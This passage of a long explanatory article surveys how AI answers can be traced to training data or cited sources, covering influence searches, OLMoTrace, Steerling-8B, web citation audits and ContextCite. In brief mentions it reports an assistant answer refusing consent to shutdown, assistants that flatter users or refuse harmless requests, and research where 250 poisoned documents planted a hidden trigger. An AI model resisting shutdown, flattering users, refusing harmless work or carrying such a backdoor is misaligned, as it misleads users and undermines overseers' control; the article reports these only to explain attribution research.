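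A larger corpus also gives the model more titles to confuse. The model trained only on the invented documents reached a citation precision of 46.7%, compared with 24.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model trained on the whole corpus. The amount of practice text per document may also have differed, so corpus size may not explain the whole gap. Even the larger corpus had only 390 million tokens, and Huang and colleagues say they don't know whether their method would keep improving, level off or get worse in much larger models.

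Covering Olmo 3's first training stage, at seven tokens of practice text for every original token, would take about 42 trillion extra tokens, more than twice the entire training data of Arcee's Trinity model. Khalifa and colleagues suggest the more practical plan of teaching citation only for sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. If a developer chose 1% of Olmo 3's first-stage data, it would need roughly 420 billion tokens of practice text, or 7% of that stage, which a large company could afford. The model would then tend to cite the chosen sources whether or not it had learned the fact from them. That might suit readers who want to check an answer, but it would be unfair to writers whose work was not chosen.

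Search is a strong alternative for that purpose. In Huang and colleagues' tests on the invented documents, a model with good search results answered 62% of questions correctly, compared with 32% for the model that relied on memory. Accuracy with search fell to 20% when the results were poor, so memory was a useful fallback. A company whose assistant already searches well would have little reason to teach it to cite from memory, unless customers or regulators wanted to know what the model had learned in training.

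## Influence searches over real training corpora

Finding where a chatbot learned a fact may require searching everything the model learned from, because the person asking, unlike researchers who invent documents to test a method, doesn't know in advance which document the method should find. The most complete search so far covered 160 billion tokens, for a model with 8 billion parameters. Searches for larger models have covered only small parts of their training data.

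### How much text researchers have searched

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, analysed four of Anthropic's research models, with up to 52 billion parameters. Earlier work had applied influence functions only to models with at most 300 million parameters. EK-FAC made the curvature feasible to compute, but the formula also requires a gradient for every passage. Calculating these gradients for a whole corpus takes about as much computation as training the model, and the team would have had to repeat it for every question.

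Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to avoid searching the whole training corpus. The first was to pick 10,000 passages for each question by keyword search and calculate influence only for those. This takes little compute, but it misses any passage that influenced the answer without sharing words with it. The second was to take at least 10 million unfiltered passages of 512 tokens, about 5 billion tokens in all, and score them against dozens of questions at once. Even that sample was only a fraction of the models' training data, and the researchers think they probably missed some passages that were more influential than the ones they found.

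Chang and colleagues searched all of their model's training data, a collection of English web text called C4 with 365 million passages. Their method, TrackStar, calculates each passage's gradient once, compresses it to 65,536 numbers and stores it. For each new question, it then has to calculate only one more gradient and compare it with the stored ones. But C4 is only about 1/37 the size of Olmo 3's first-stage data, and the model completed just 32% of factual prompts correctly.

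*LoRIF* used the largest model, Apertus-70B, an open Swiss model trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The search covered 3.8 million examples from a later fine-tuning stage, each cut to 512 tokens, but no text from the first stage. The paper calls its method practical "at frontier scale" but acknowledges that nobody has yet tried it on a full first-stage corpus.

| Search | Parameters in the largest model | Text searched | Size compared with the model's first-stage data |
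|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion | About 5 billion tokens, or 10,000 selected passages per question | A small fraction |
| Choe and colleagues | 8 billion (Llama 3) | 1 billion tokens | Less than 1/15,000 |
| Chang and colleagues | 8 billion | 160 billion tokens | All of it |
| *LoRIF* | 70 billion | At most 1.9 billion tokens, all from fine-tuning | About 1/7,700 |

### The cost of a full search

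The gradient of one passage takes up 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, so a billion passages would need 16 million terabytes. Compressing each gradient to 65,536 numbers reduces this to about 131 terabytes, which a large company can easily afford. TrackStar's index took 87 terabytes for only 365 million passages because it used about four bytes per number. Olmo 3's first-stage data would make about 13.5 billion passages of the same average length as TrackStar's, and indexing them at two bytes per number would take about 1,800 terabytes.

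However, compression makes the estimates less accurate. Chang and colleagues' results for the 8-billion-parameter model were still improving at 65,536 numbers per passage, but they didn't have enough memory to store more. In LoRIF's retraining test on GPT-2, cutting the storage of an earlier method from 575 to 64 gigabytes lowered its linear datamodeling score from 0.31 to 0.14. EK-FAC without compressed gradients scored 0.39, but it took 20 hours to process a set of questions, compared with under four minutes for the earlier method.

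LoRIF saves space by arranging the compressed gradient for each layer in a grid, then storing one column and one row whose products approximate the whole grid. For a 256 by 256 grid, it keeps 512 numbers instead of 65,536. The saved space allows a larger grid, which improves accuracy more than the approximation reduces it. On Apertus-70B, LoRIF needed about a fifth of the earlier method's storage and time, and the passages it found raised the probability of the model's answers about one and a half times as much as the earlier method's passages did.

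We can use these figures to estimate the storage and time needed to search all 15 trillion tokens. At the same storage per passage, the index would take up about 2.8 petabytes. Comparing it with 1,000 questions would take about 20 days on the experiment's hardware, or a few hours on a few hundred such machines. Calculating all the gradients beforehand would still take the most computation.

Cheng, Bae and colleagues reached similar conclusions in their 2024 feasibility report, *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*. They estimated that storing 60 billion passages at 16,384 numbers each would take about a petabyte, which implies one byte per number. They also expected each search to take longer than writing the answer, but to still be feasible for a leading lab. A developer could avoid a separate gradient calculation by saving gradients during training, and Liu and colleagues' dattri-LLM software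 can capture them without changing the training program. But a gradient saved halfway through training describes the model at that point rather than the finished model.

In June 2024, Cheng and colleagues expected it to take at least two years, and possibly four or five, for anyone to demonstrate efficient and accurate attribution on a frontier model, even for a lab's internal use. They thought a lab could then offer it to the public within three to six months if it wanted to. Their estimate puts the internal version between mid-2026 and mid-2029. The early end of that range has passed, and no lab appears to have published a search of a frontier model's full corpus, although one may have done it privately. Cheng and colleagues correctly expected attribution to fine-tuning data to come first, because there is much less of it.

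Cheng and colleagues were less sure about accuracy. Nobody had measured how much compression harms the results for a very large model, and there was no good way to do so. This still seems a bigger obstacle than storage. A company might pay for as much computation as a second training run, but probably not if it can't check whether the resulting citations are accurate.

### Influential passages that don't state the fact

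Chang and colleagues compared three ways of searching C4 for the sources of 5,415 facts. They used another model to judge whether each passage stated the fact, and that model was wrong about 12% of the time. They then measured the influence of each of the top ten passages with the one-step training test.

| Search method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the probability of the right answer |
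|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Similarity of meaning | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Keyword search was better at finding passages that support an answer, and TrackStar was better at finding passages that influence it, but many of TrackStar's passages would look strange as citations. For the fact that the runner Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, its top passage was about a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have been guessing the city from the name. For the country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, the top passage gave details of a recording by an Amsterdam orchestra. Some results were noise, such as a podcast page for the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit.

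Such passages can still help a developer. When Chang and colleagues traced 1,592 wrong answers, they found passages supporting 28.5% of them, often because the question had more than one right answer. For example, the model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom and the answer key placed it in Australia, but both countries have a Victoria Park. Most of the other influential passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing.

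Word order may be another reason why support and influence differ. Grosse and colleagues found that a passage had almost no influence unless the words related to the question came before those related to the answer. If this holds generally, a page stating that "1932 saw the opening of the Sydney Harbour Bridge" would support the opening date but have little influence on the answer when someone asks when the bridge opened.

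However, the one-step test may underestimate passages that state the fact, because a model that already knows the fact has little left to learn from them. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences known to state the fact raised the probability of the right answer by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for sentences chosen by TrackStar. Matlin and colleagues point out that some evidence available during training is missing from the final model, so *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses copies of the model saved at earlier points.

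A chatbot could try to give citations that are both causal and readable by running an influence search and showing only the passages that also state the fact. Based on TrackStar's figures, it would find such a passage for about half the facts. For the rest, it could leave the answer without a citation or show a supporting page, clearly labeled as one that may not be where the model learned the fact. Even the passages that passed both tests would be only probable causes, since nobody retrained the model without them.

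The evidence on whether larger models will close this gap is mixed. The gap narrowed with model size in Chang and colleagues' tests, but Grosse and colleagues found that the passages influencing larger models had a more abstract connection to the answer. In one of their examples, the answer was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. The most influential passages for an 810-million-parameter model only shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the answer. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they included a science-fiction scene about a computer whose crew is about to leave it and a story about a man close to death in the desert.

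These findings are compatible because Chang and colleagues tested only simple facts, while Grosse and colleagues also looked at role-play, programming and arguments. As models improve, it might therefore become easier to cite the training data behind a date but harder to do so for an opinion.

### Answers that need reasoning

When a model works out an answer, that answer may not appear in its training data. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they scored how much each of 5 million training passages (2.5 billion tokens in total) influenced 40 factual answers and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions were simple ones on two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations.

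They then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential passages for each question. For factual questions, they found the answer 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, though they had asked the larger model about more obscure facts. For mathematical questions, they found it 7.4% of the time with the smaller model and never with the larger one. Gaps in the sample don't fully explain this, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, sampled passages ranked below the top 500 contained the answer to one of the steps.

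The influential passages often explained a method instead. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 included a passage that showed how to calculate a slope, either as a formula or in code. Passages that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence answers to the others, which wasn't true of most factual questions. A chatbot could cite a page like this as the source of its method, and a student might find it more helpful than a page that happened to contain the same numbers. But the same few pages would appear under every slope question, and none would show that a particular calculation was right.

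It's less clear whether reasoning draws on more documents than recalling facts does. Relative to how much information the answer contained, each passage usually had less influence on a mathematical answer than on a factual one. But for the larger model, the highest-ranked passages accounted for a larger share of the total positive influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones, the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning drew on more documents. Ruis and colleagues suggest this may be because models need to see a fact many times to memorise it, but they warn that the result could be noise. They also can't rule out that their sample missed the most important passages for reasoning, although they consider this unlikely.

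The influence on an answer, factual or otherwise, can also be spread across many passages. When Grosse and colleagues tested their 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the question. One percent of 10 million passages is 100,000, far too many for a list of references.

The training data behind an answer can come from another subject. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to fine-tuning data and found that difficult mathematics problems helped models write code, while easy coding problems helped with mathematics. A correct citation for a working program could therefore be an algebra exercise, which would surprise a programmer.

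### Later training stages

Most of these searches cover only part of the training process. Ruis and colleagues used fine-tuned models to write the answers but left the fine-tuning data out of their search. Grosse and colleagues warn that their results concern how the first stage of training made a response possible, not why the finished assistant gave that response rather than another. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the calculation to multiple stages of training, but one of its main accuracy tests used a model with only about 1.6 million parameters.

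Reinforcement learning is harder to trace. The model writes several attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more probable. These attempts, called rollouts, are the training text, so there is no human author to cite. Removing a rollout from an early round would also change what the model learns and therefore the rollouts it writes in later rounds, but ordinary attribution methods assume that the rest of the training data would stay the same. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) shows that replaying the recorded data is not generally enough to work out a rollout's full effect, though it can be under certain conditions. *RL-IF* (2026) proposes a way to estimate effects on later rounds.

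In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested existing methods on a behaviour with a known cause. He first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ten examples to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Then, early in reinforcement learning, he gave extra reward to some of the rollouts that contained "QZXBT". In a closely matched earlier experiment with three training runs, removing the rewarded rollouts and retraining had made the behaviour 15 to 35 percentage points less common, while removing the same number of other rollouts had made no difference.

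The attribution methods identified the right training steps more than four times as often as chance, but ranking the steps by the size of their gradients, without any information about the behaviour, worked about as well. The methods could identify which steps had changed the model, but not which rollouts had taught it the behaviour. When Nautiyal examined individual rollouts, the results varied between training runs, and even between two sets of rollouts from the same model. Gradients for the "QZXBT" tokens alone gave a more consistent signal, so tracing specific words may work better than tracing whole rollouts. The experiment used one small model with an artificial behaviour, but it should have been an easy case because the cause was concentrated in a known set of rollouts.

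Developers can use attribution at this stage without producing citations. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses it to filter out rollouts that may have reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. For users, the most accurate reference might be the set of problems the model was trained on and the program that scored its work.

Distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the answers of a stronger "teacher", adds another step. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared the probabilities that the teacher, the original student and the distilled model assigned to each sentence of the distilled model's answer. They attributed a sentence to the teacher if the teacher assigned it a much higher probability than the original student did. On difficult science and mathematics questions, most sentences were either attributed to the teacher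 or were ones that the teacher and the original student could both already produce and that distillation had made more likely.

This comparison identifies a model but not a document. To find the document, someone would have to search the teacher's training data, which may be secret. The method also relies on differences in probability, and the team did not retrain the student without particular examples from the teacher.

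Developers have a better chance of tracing synthetic text if they keep records of how they made it. *From Behavior to Provenance* traces the behaviour of models for tabular data to artificial training tasks, then to the process that generated those tasks, and checks the results by removing tasks and retraining. A developer could do something similar for a corpus like Arcee's, which contains trillions of tokens of rephrased web pages, by recording each page's original address. An influence search would find the rephrased page, and the record would lead to the original.

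The influence search could still pick the wrong paraphrase. Even if it picks the right one, the model that rephrased the page may have added a date from its own memory or changed the one that was there. The citation would then lead to the original page, which wouldn't contain the date in the answer.

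## Systems in use that show their sources

The systems that already show sources to the public search for matching documents or supporting sources, which takes less computation than calculating influence. OLMoTrace searches for training documents that share wording with an answer, and Steerling-8B searches for training passages on similar subjects. Assistants with web search link to pages they fetched after the user asked, and those pages may never have been in the training data.

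### Finding the same words in the training data

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that publishes its models' training data, launched OLMoTrace in April 2025. It runs in the Ai2 Playground, a website where anyone can chat with Ai2's OLMo models. OLMoTrace highlights phrases in an answer that appear word for word in the model's training data, and lists documents that contain them. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes searching the data from every stage of a 32-billion-parameter model's training, a total of 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents.

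Reading that much text for each answer would take too long, so the developers prepare an index called a suffix array. A suffix is all the text from one position in the corpus to the end. The index lists the suffixes in alphabetical order, so passages that begin with the same words are next to each other, wherever they occur in the corpus.

If an answer contains "opened in 1932 after eight years of work", the program looks up where this text would belong in the sorted list. If the corpus doesn't contain the whole phrase, one of the two entries next to that place will start with the longest opening part of the phrase that the corpus does contain, perhaps "opened in 1932 after eight". Even with 4.6 trillion entries, the program can find the place by halving the list about 42 times. It repeats the search from every starting point in the answer and drops any match that lies inside a longer one.

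Many of the remaining matches are stock expressions. To find the more distinctive ones, OLMoTrace multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each phrase and keeps the phrases with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It fetches up to ten documents for each phrase and ranks them by the keywords they share with the question and the answer.

In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took an average of 4.46 seconds. It ran on a single machine with 40 terabytes of disk space and no graphics processors. TrackStar's index of compressed gradients, by comparison, took up 87 terabytes for a corpus about 1/29 the size. Liu and colleagues point out that any company with access to a model's full training data could offer the same service. Developers, at least, can therefore already find the documents that share an answer's wording.

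### What a match is worth

One example in the paper is an answer about the construction of the Space Needle for the 1962 World's Fair. OLMoTrace found a phrase from the answer in the training data. For most documents from the first stage of training, it also gives the address of the original web page, so a user can read the phrase in context and decide whether to trust the page.

The results are often less helpful than this. Liu and colleagues asked one expert to rate the top five documents for each of the 98 conversations on a scale from 0 to 3. The first document averaged 1.90, and all five together averaged 1.43. Ratings by the OpenAI model GPT-4o mostly agreed with the expert's, so the team then used it to judge documents while adjusting the settings. The adjustments raised GPT-4o's average rating from 1.73 to 1.82 for the first document and from 1.28 to 1.50 for the top five. These scores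 are middling, and they measure only whether a document is relevant to the conversation. The conversations came from Ai2's internal use, and the study did not ask ordinary users what they thought.

Willison (2025), an outside user, was disappointed with OLMoTrace in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*. He asked a newer Ai2 model to write a conference biography of him, and it wrongly stated that he had co-founded the AI company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. None of the documents that OLMoTrace highlighted had anything to do with him, including one that matched the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in". A model can build a false statement entirely from phrases in its training data, so a highlighted phrase doesn't indicate that the statement is true.

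Even a correct statement may be split across several matches. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes an answer about the singer Celine Dion in which one match ends with "when she won the 1988" and the next begins with "Eurovision Song Contest". Neither match contains the whole claim, so the reader still has to find a document that does.

Exact matching also fails when someone has changed the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code snippets with renamed variables and other identifiers. Each new name breaks a long match into short fragments that occur in many programs. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed identifier. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it fell behind by 30 to 45 percentage points on a measure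 of how highly each method ranked the true source. Tracing a paraphrased newspaper article to its source would presumably be difficult for the same reason.

OLMoTrace therefore provides only matching documents. As the retraining experiment with deleted passages showed, a match doesn't establish that the document caused the answer. Liu and colleagues warn readers not to treat the documents as causes of the output, or as "supporting evidence or citations" for it. In *Going beyond open data*, a blog post for the launch, Liu (2025) wrote only that the tool lets people inspect where models "may have learned" certain word sequences.

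Ai2 made bolder claims in its launch announcement, where it recommended OLMoTrace for checking facts and described it as providing "the data traces required for AI governance, auditing, and regulation". A match can prove to an auditor that a text was in the training data, which is useful in a dispute about copying. But the auditor would need a different tool to find out why a model gave a harmful answer.

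Ai2 still supported OLMoTrace when it released its Olmo 3 models in November 2025, and it promised "full traceability back to training data" in *Olmo 3*. The tool's status a year later is less certain. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the models and left Ai2 in 2026, recalls in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that changes were clearly coming after that release. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 announced a week of new open releases, and its website still linked to the Playground. The announcement doesn't mention OLMoTrace, but there seems to have been no notice that the tool has closed.

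### A model with concepts built in

Guide Labs, which develops interpretable AI, went further by changing the model itself. It released Steerling-8B, with 8 billion parameters, in February 2026 and published a technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, in June. Steerling is a diffusion language model, so it starts with a block of blank positions and fills them in over several steps, instead of always writing the next token.

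The main innovation is a concept layer just before the output. In an ordinary model, the last layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, and the model uses these to calculate a score for every possible token. Steerling first rewrites the list as a sum of three parts:

- labelled concepts, of which there are about 33,000, such as "Risk and Danger";
- about 100,000 further concepts that the model discovered in training and that have no labels;
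- a residual, which is whatever the concepts leave out.

Each concept has its own list of numbers, which the model multiplies by how strongly the concept is active. If k is the total for the labelled concepts, u the total for the unlabelled ones, r the residual and W the output weights for a particular token, then

score of the token = k · W + u · W + r · W

This equation is exact. If the token "1932" gets a score of 8 and the concept "bridges" contributes 3 of that, removing the contribution would lower the score to 5. A developer can also strengthen or suppress a concept to change what the model writes, without retraining it.

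To label the concepts, Guide Labs used AI to tag millions of documents, merged the tags into a standard list, and trained a smaller model to apply the list to the whole training corpus. It then showed people the words most typical of a concept and asked them to rate how well different names fitted, on a scale from 1 to 5. In this test of only 34 concepts, the automatic labels averaged 3.98 and names written by other people averaged 3.50. In an earlier test of 100 concepts, people described the typical words as noisy or incoherent in 17% of responses.

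So Steerling gives part of an internal explanation. For the question "Should I put all my savings into one stock?", the concepts that contributed most to one part of its answer included "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". That is plausible and quite informative, but it doesn't explain how the rest of the network activated those concepts. For a question about the Sydney Harbour Bridge, it might show that the model used concepts related to bridges and dates, but not why it answered 1932 rather than 1931. Guide Labs doesn't claim that people can understand the entire model.

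When Guide Labs launched *Steerling-8B* (2026), it reported that over 84% of the contribution to the model's output came from the concept layer. But this figure combines labelled and unlabelled concepts, so the share a person could readily understand may be much smaller.

### How Steerling finds similar training passages

Steerling's search for training data is separate from the concept layer's exact arithmetic. While labelling the corpus, Guide Labs also converted each of the corpus's 11 billion chunks of text (around 150 tokens each for web text) into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the chunk's meaning. Guide Labs compressed each embedding from 4,096 bytes to 64, which reduced the index to about 808 gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary disk.

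After Steerling writes a chunk of an answer, the system averages the model's internal activity over that chunk. A small neural network converts the average into the same kind of embedding that the training chunks have, and the system returns the training chunks whose embeddings are closest. For the answer about savings, it returned passages on the risk of missing the right moment to invest, preparing for turbulent times, and having $500,000 tied up in stocks. Users can look up the passages' web addresses.

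In its launch post, Guide Labs called Steerling the first interpretable model that can "trace any token it generates" to its training data, and said this data "drove the output". The post's demonstration was less specific, showing the mix of broad sources, such as arXiv and Wikipedia, behind the concepts in each part of an answer.

The technical report makes a much weaker claim. Under the words "Similarity not causation", it explains that the search does not try to estimate what would have happened if a passage had been missing from the training data. It later calls the results "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". Steerling's passages are therefore matching documents, chosen for similar meaning instead of identical wording.

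The report defines a good match as a passage that the model itself represents as similar to its output. But the embeddings in the index come from a different model, so the system needs a network to translate between the two models' representations. The results thus depend partly on which passages have similar embeddings in the other model. This could matter a lot, because Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 attribution methods and found that different kinds of similarity often lead to very different rankings.

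Guide Labs tested the index by searching for 1,000 chunks that were already in it, and the right one was among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This is good evidence that compression rarely loses a passage, but it doesn't show whether Steerling learned anything from the passages it displays. A harder test would use near-copies that keep the subject but leave out the fact, like those in *DataDignity*.

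Guide Labs' own standards give a good reason not to call this attribution. Its report criticises other methods of explaining models because their explanations don't reliably predict what happens when someone intervenes. By that standard, an account of where an answer came from should predict the effect of removing the passages it names, which a similarity score doesn't do. There don't seem to be any independent tests of Steerling's explanations yet, so nearly all the evidence comes from the company that built it.

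The concept layer doesn't appear to make the model much worse. Guide Labs reports that Steerling's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. At launch it beat Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B on the average of seven benchmarks, though both date from 2023 and are far behind today's leading systems. In smaller experiments, the performance lost by adding concepts stayed roughly constant as computation grew about a thousandfold. The concept layer makes up 4% of Steerling's parameters, and Guide Labs expects this to fall below 1% in the largest models. If that is right, a leading lab could build in concepts without making its model much worse or larger, but it would be best to do so from the start of training.

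### Answers from pages fetched on the spot

Most people who see citations in an AI answer see links to web pages. The assistant finds these by retrieval-augmented generation, which involves four steps:

1. The model, or a program attached to it, turns the user's question into search queries.
2. A search engine returns pages, and software selects passages from them.
3. The software places those passages in the model's input, along with the question.
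4. The model writes an answer and adds links to the passages it presents as its sources.

The model's parameters don't change. The documents can also come from a company's private files or a library of legal cases. Because the software has a list of the documents it fetched, it can give a real address for each one, which a model writing references from memory can't guarantee.

Some tools look for a supporting source after the model has answered. Liu and colleagues mention a feature of Google's Gemini app that highlights parts of a finished answer and shows similar results from Google Search. These results can't have influenced the answer, but they may be what a reader needs to check it.

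The process can go wrong at several points. The assistant may not search, or it may search but not cite what it read. It may cite a page that doesn't support the statement, or one that supports it but is unreliable. Audits usually test for only some of these failures.

### Searches without citations

In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined whether assistants cite the pages they visit. They used 13,929 answers that 11 models gave in March and April 2025 on LMArena, a website where people compare models by asking two of them the same question. The models, all in search mode, were four versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, two of Google's Gemini (2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro) and five of Sonar, from the AI search company Perplexity.

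| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers examined | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| No page visited, according to the search log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| No citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Median number of pages visited | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median number of pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |

Overall, 15.6% of the answers had no recorded page visit and 30% had no citation. The researchers counted only links that appeared in the search log, so an answer whose links were all broken or unrecorded counted as having no citation. The logs may also be incomplete. GPT-4o seemed to cite nearly everything it read, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's logs left out pages the model had read but not cited. About 7% of GPT-4o's citations pointed to pages that weren't in its log.

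The answers came through the companies' programming interfaces, so the public apps may have shown more links. All of these models are also more than a year and a half old. The number of citations depends heavily on design, and this is the finding most likely to last. For the same question, the models added between 0.19 and 0.45 citations for each additional page they visited. A company that wanted its assistant to credit more of what it reads could probably make that change quickly.

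### Errors in cited answers

Strauss and colleagues did not check whether the cited pages supported the answers, but journalists have looked into this for news. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and concluded that all of them were bad at citing news.

One of the largest audits followed in October 2025, when the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published a test of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 media organisations took part, across 18 countries and 14 languages. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that the organisations checked 3,000 answers to common news questions, such as whether Donald Trump can run for a third term. The journalists who graded the answers didn't know which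 assistant had written them.

*Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* says that journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. They found serious problems with sources in 31% and major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. These are percentages of answers, and one answer can contain many links, so we can't conclude that 31% of the citations were wrong.

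An earlier BBC study in February 2025 had found significant problems in more than half of the answers it checked, and DW describes the change since then as a minor improvement. The EBU and BBC complained that developers had not made these errors a priority. The EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research regularly, but a 2026 round doesn't seem to have appeared. Models have improved enormously since October 2025, so these error rates are probably too high for the best current assistants, though it is unclear by how much.

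More recent tests of whether assistants repeat false claims have had mixed results. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, when in fact Russia had shelled it. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims.

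The same month, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had given it misinformation about fake content and false claims online. Full Fact had already written about the claims, so the evidence the models needed was available on the web. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its new benchmark for AI answers, reports that a chatbot can change its answer from one day to the next. An audit may therefore miss errors that a user would see, or find errors that a user would not.

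An accurate link can also lead to a bad source. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders found chatbots passing on material from sanctioned Russian state media. If the chatbot names the outlet, the reader can at least see where the claim came from.

### Testing whether a supplied passage mattered

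An assistant may cite a page for an answer the model would have given without it. It may even cite a passage that contradicts the answer, as *Cited but Unused* reports.

Researchers can test directly whether a model relied on a document placed in its input. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removes some of the supplied sentences and measures how much less probable the model's original statement becomes. If the statement "the footbridge opened in 1987" has a probability of 90% with a newsletter in the input and 5% without it, the model was relying on the newsletter.

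Testing every combination of sentences would take too long, so ContextCite tests a few dozen random ones. In each, every sentence has an even chance of staying in. The method then fits a simple equation to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here p is the probability of the statement, and v₁ is 1 if the first sentence was present and 0 if it wasn't. The weight w₁ is that sentence's score, and b is a constant. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure pushes most of the weights to zero, because usually only a few sentences matter. When the researchers tested Meta's Llama-3-8B on a set of questions, 95% of its statements depended on six sentences or fewer, although the input could contain hundreds.

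In one example, the researchers gave the model a 98-sentence Wikipedia article and asked about the weather in Antarctica in January. After 32 trials, ContextCite traced the answer mainly to two sentences. One gives the range of average monthly temperatures at McMurdo Station, from −26°C in August to −3°C in January, which the model had misread as the range for January alone. ContextCite found the source of this mistake, whereas a search for supporting sources would have found nothing in the article.

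ContextCite identifies causal sources, but only among the documents supplied with the question. If the model answered from memory, no sentence in those documents should get a high score. The scores therefore separate statements that a web citation can explain from those that would need training data attribution.

The same test takes far more computation for training data. Removing a sentence from the input leaves the model unchanged, so each trial only requires it to score an answer it has already written, but removing a training document means training another model. The 32 trials on the Antarctica article probably involved fewer than 100,000 tokens. If each trial instead used a random half of Olmo 3's first-stage training data, 32 trials would involve about 95 trillion tokens, roughly a billion times as many. Even then, 32 trials would be far too few to pick out a few important documents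 among billions. Retraining also adds random variation, whereas a fixed model gives a fixed answer practically the same probability every time.

Repeated facts are hard to attribute here as well. Suppose an assistant fetches ten news stories that all give the same date. Each story affects the answer only when the other nine are absent, which happens in one random trial out of 512, so ContextCite would probably give all ten low scores. A developer who suspects this can remove all ten at once and see the result in seconds, which nobody can do with a thousand training documents.

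AI companies could run such checks on their own assistants today. An assistant could mark each link to show whether the page changed the answer or merely agrees with it. The method needs the probabilities that the model assigns to its words, which normally only the provider has.

### Is a web link enough?

If most people only want to check an answer, web citations may satisfy them, and companies will have little reason to pay to trace training data. Reeves (2026) offers some evidence for this in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reporting that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click on links. People who don't open a web page are unlikely to demand a list of training documents, which would often be harder to read and less relevant.

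People can trust an answer because of its links without opening them. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, discusses a survey suggesting that people's trust in AI answers depends on the news organisations cited. This gives companies a commercial reason to display familiar names, but no reason to find out whether the model learned the fact elsewhere, such as from an obscure forum post.

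For ordinary factual questions, this argument is largely right. The computing needed for an influence search would be hard to justify when a web search can find a good page in about a second.

But no web page can show why an assistant flatters its users or refuses harmless requests. In September 2026, Ai2 described how Goodfire had used the institute's open data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test ways of correcting it. Researchers at Georgia Tech have run influence functions on the same kind of data to trace the sources of a model's social reasoning, according to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026). Developers have good reasons to do this work even if users don't ask for it.

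Security is another reason. Willison cites Anthropic research in which as few as 250 malicious documents gave a large model a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour. A company that discovered such a trigger would want to find the documents behind it, and searching the web for supporting pages would not help.

Some organisations also need to know what a model learned from before they can use it. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) describes Sourcelume, an Apache Software Foundation project to build a small model with complete records of its data and licences. Nierbeck and Goodyear complain that questions about a model's training data currently get no proper answer. These records would not identify the cause of a particular answer, but they would make it much easier to look for one.

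These needs come mostly from developers and business customers, and web links do little to meet them. Companies will therefore probably keep improving training data attribution for their own use. They have much less incentive to show the results to the public, since most users seem content with a web link and every citation would reveal something about the training data.

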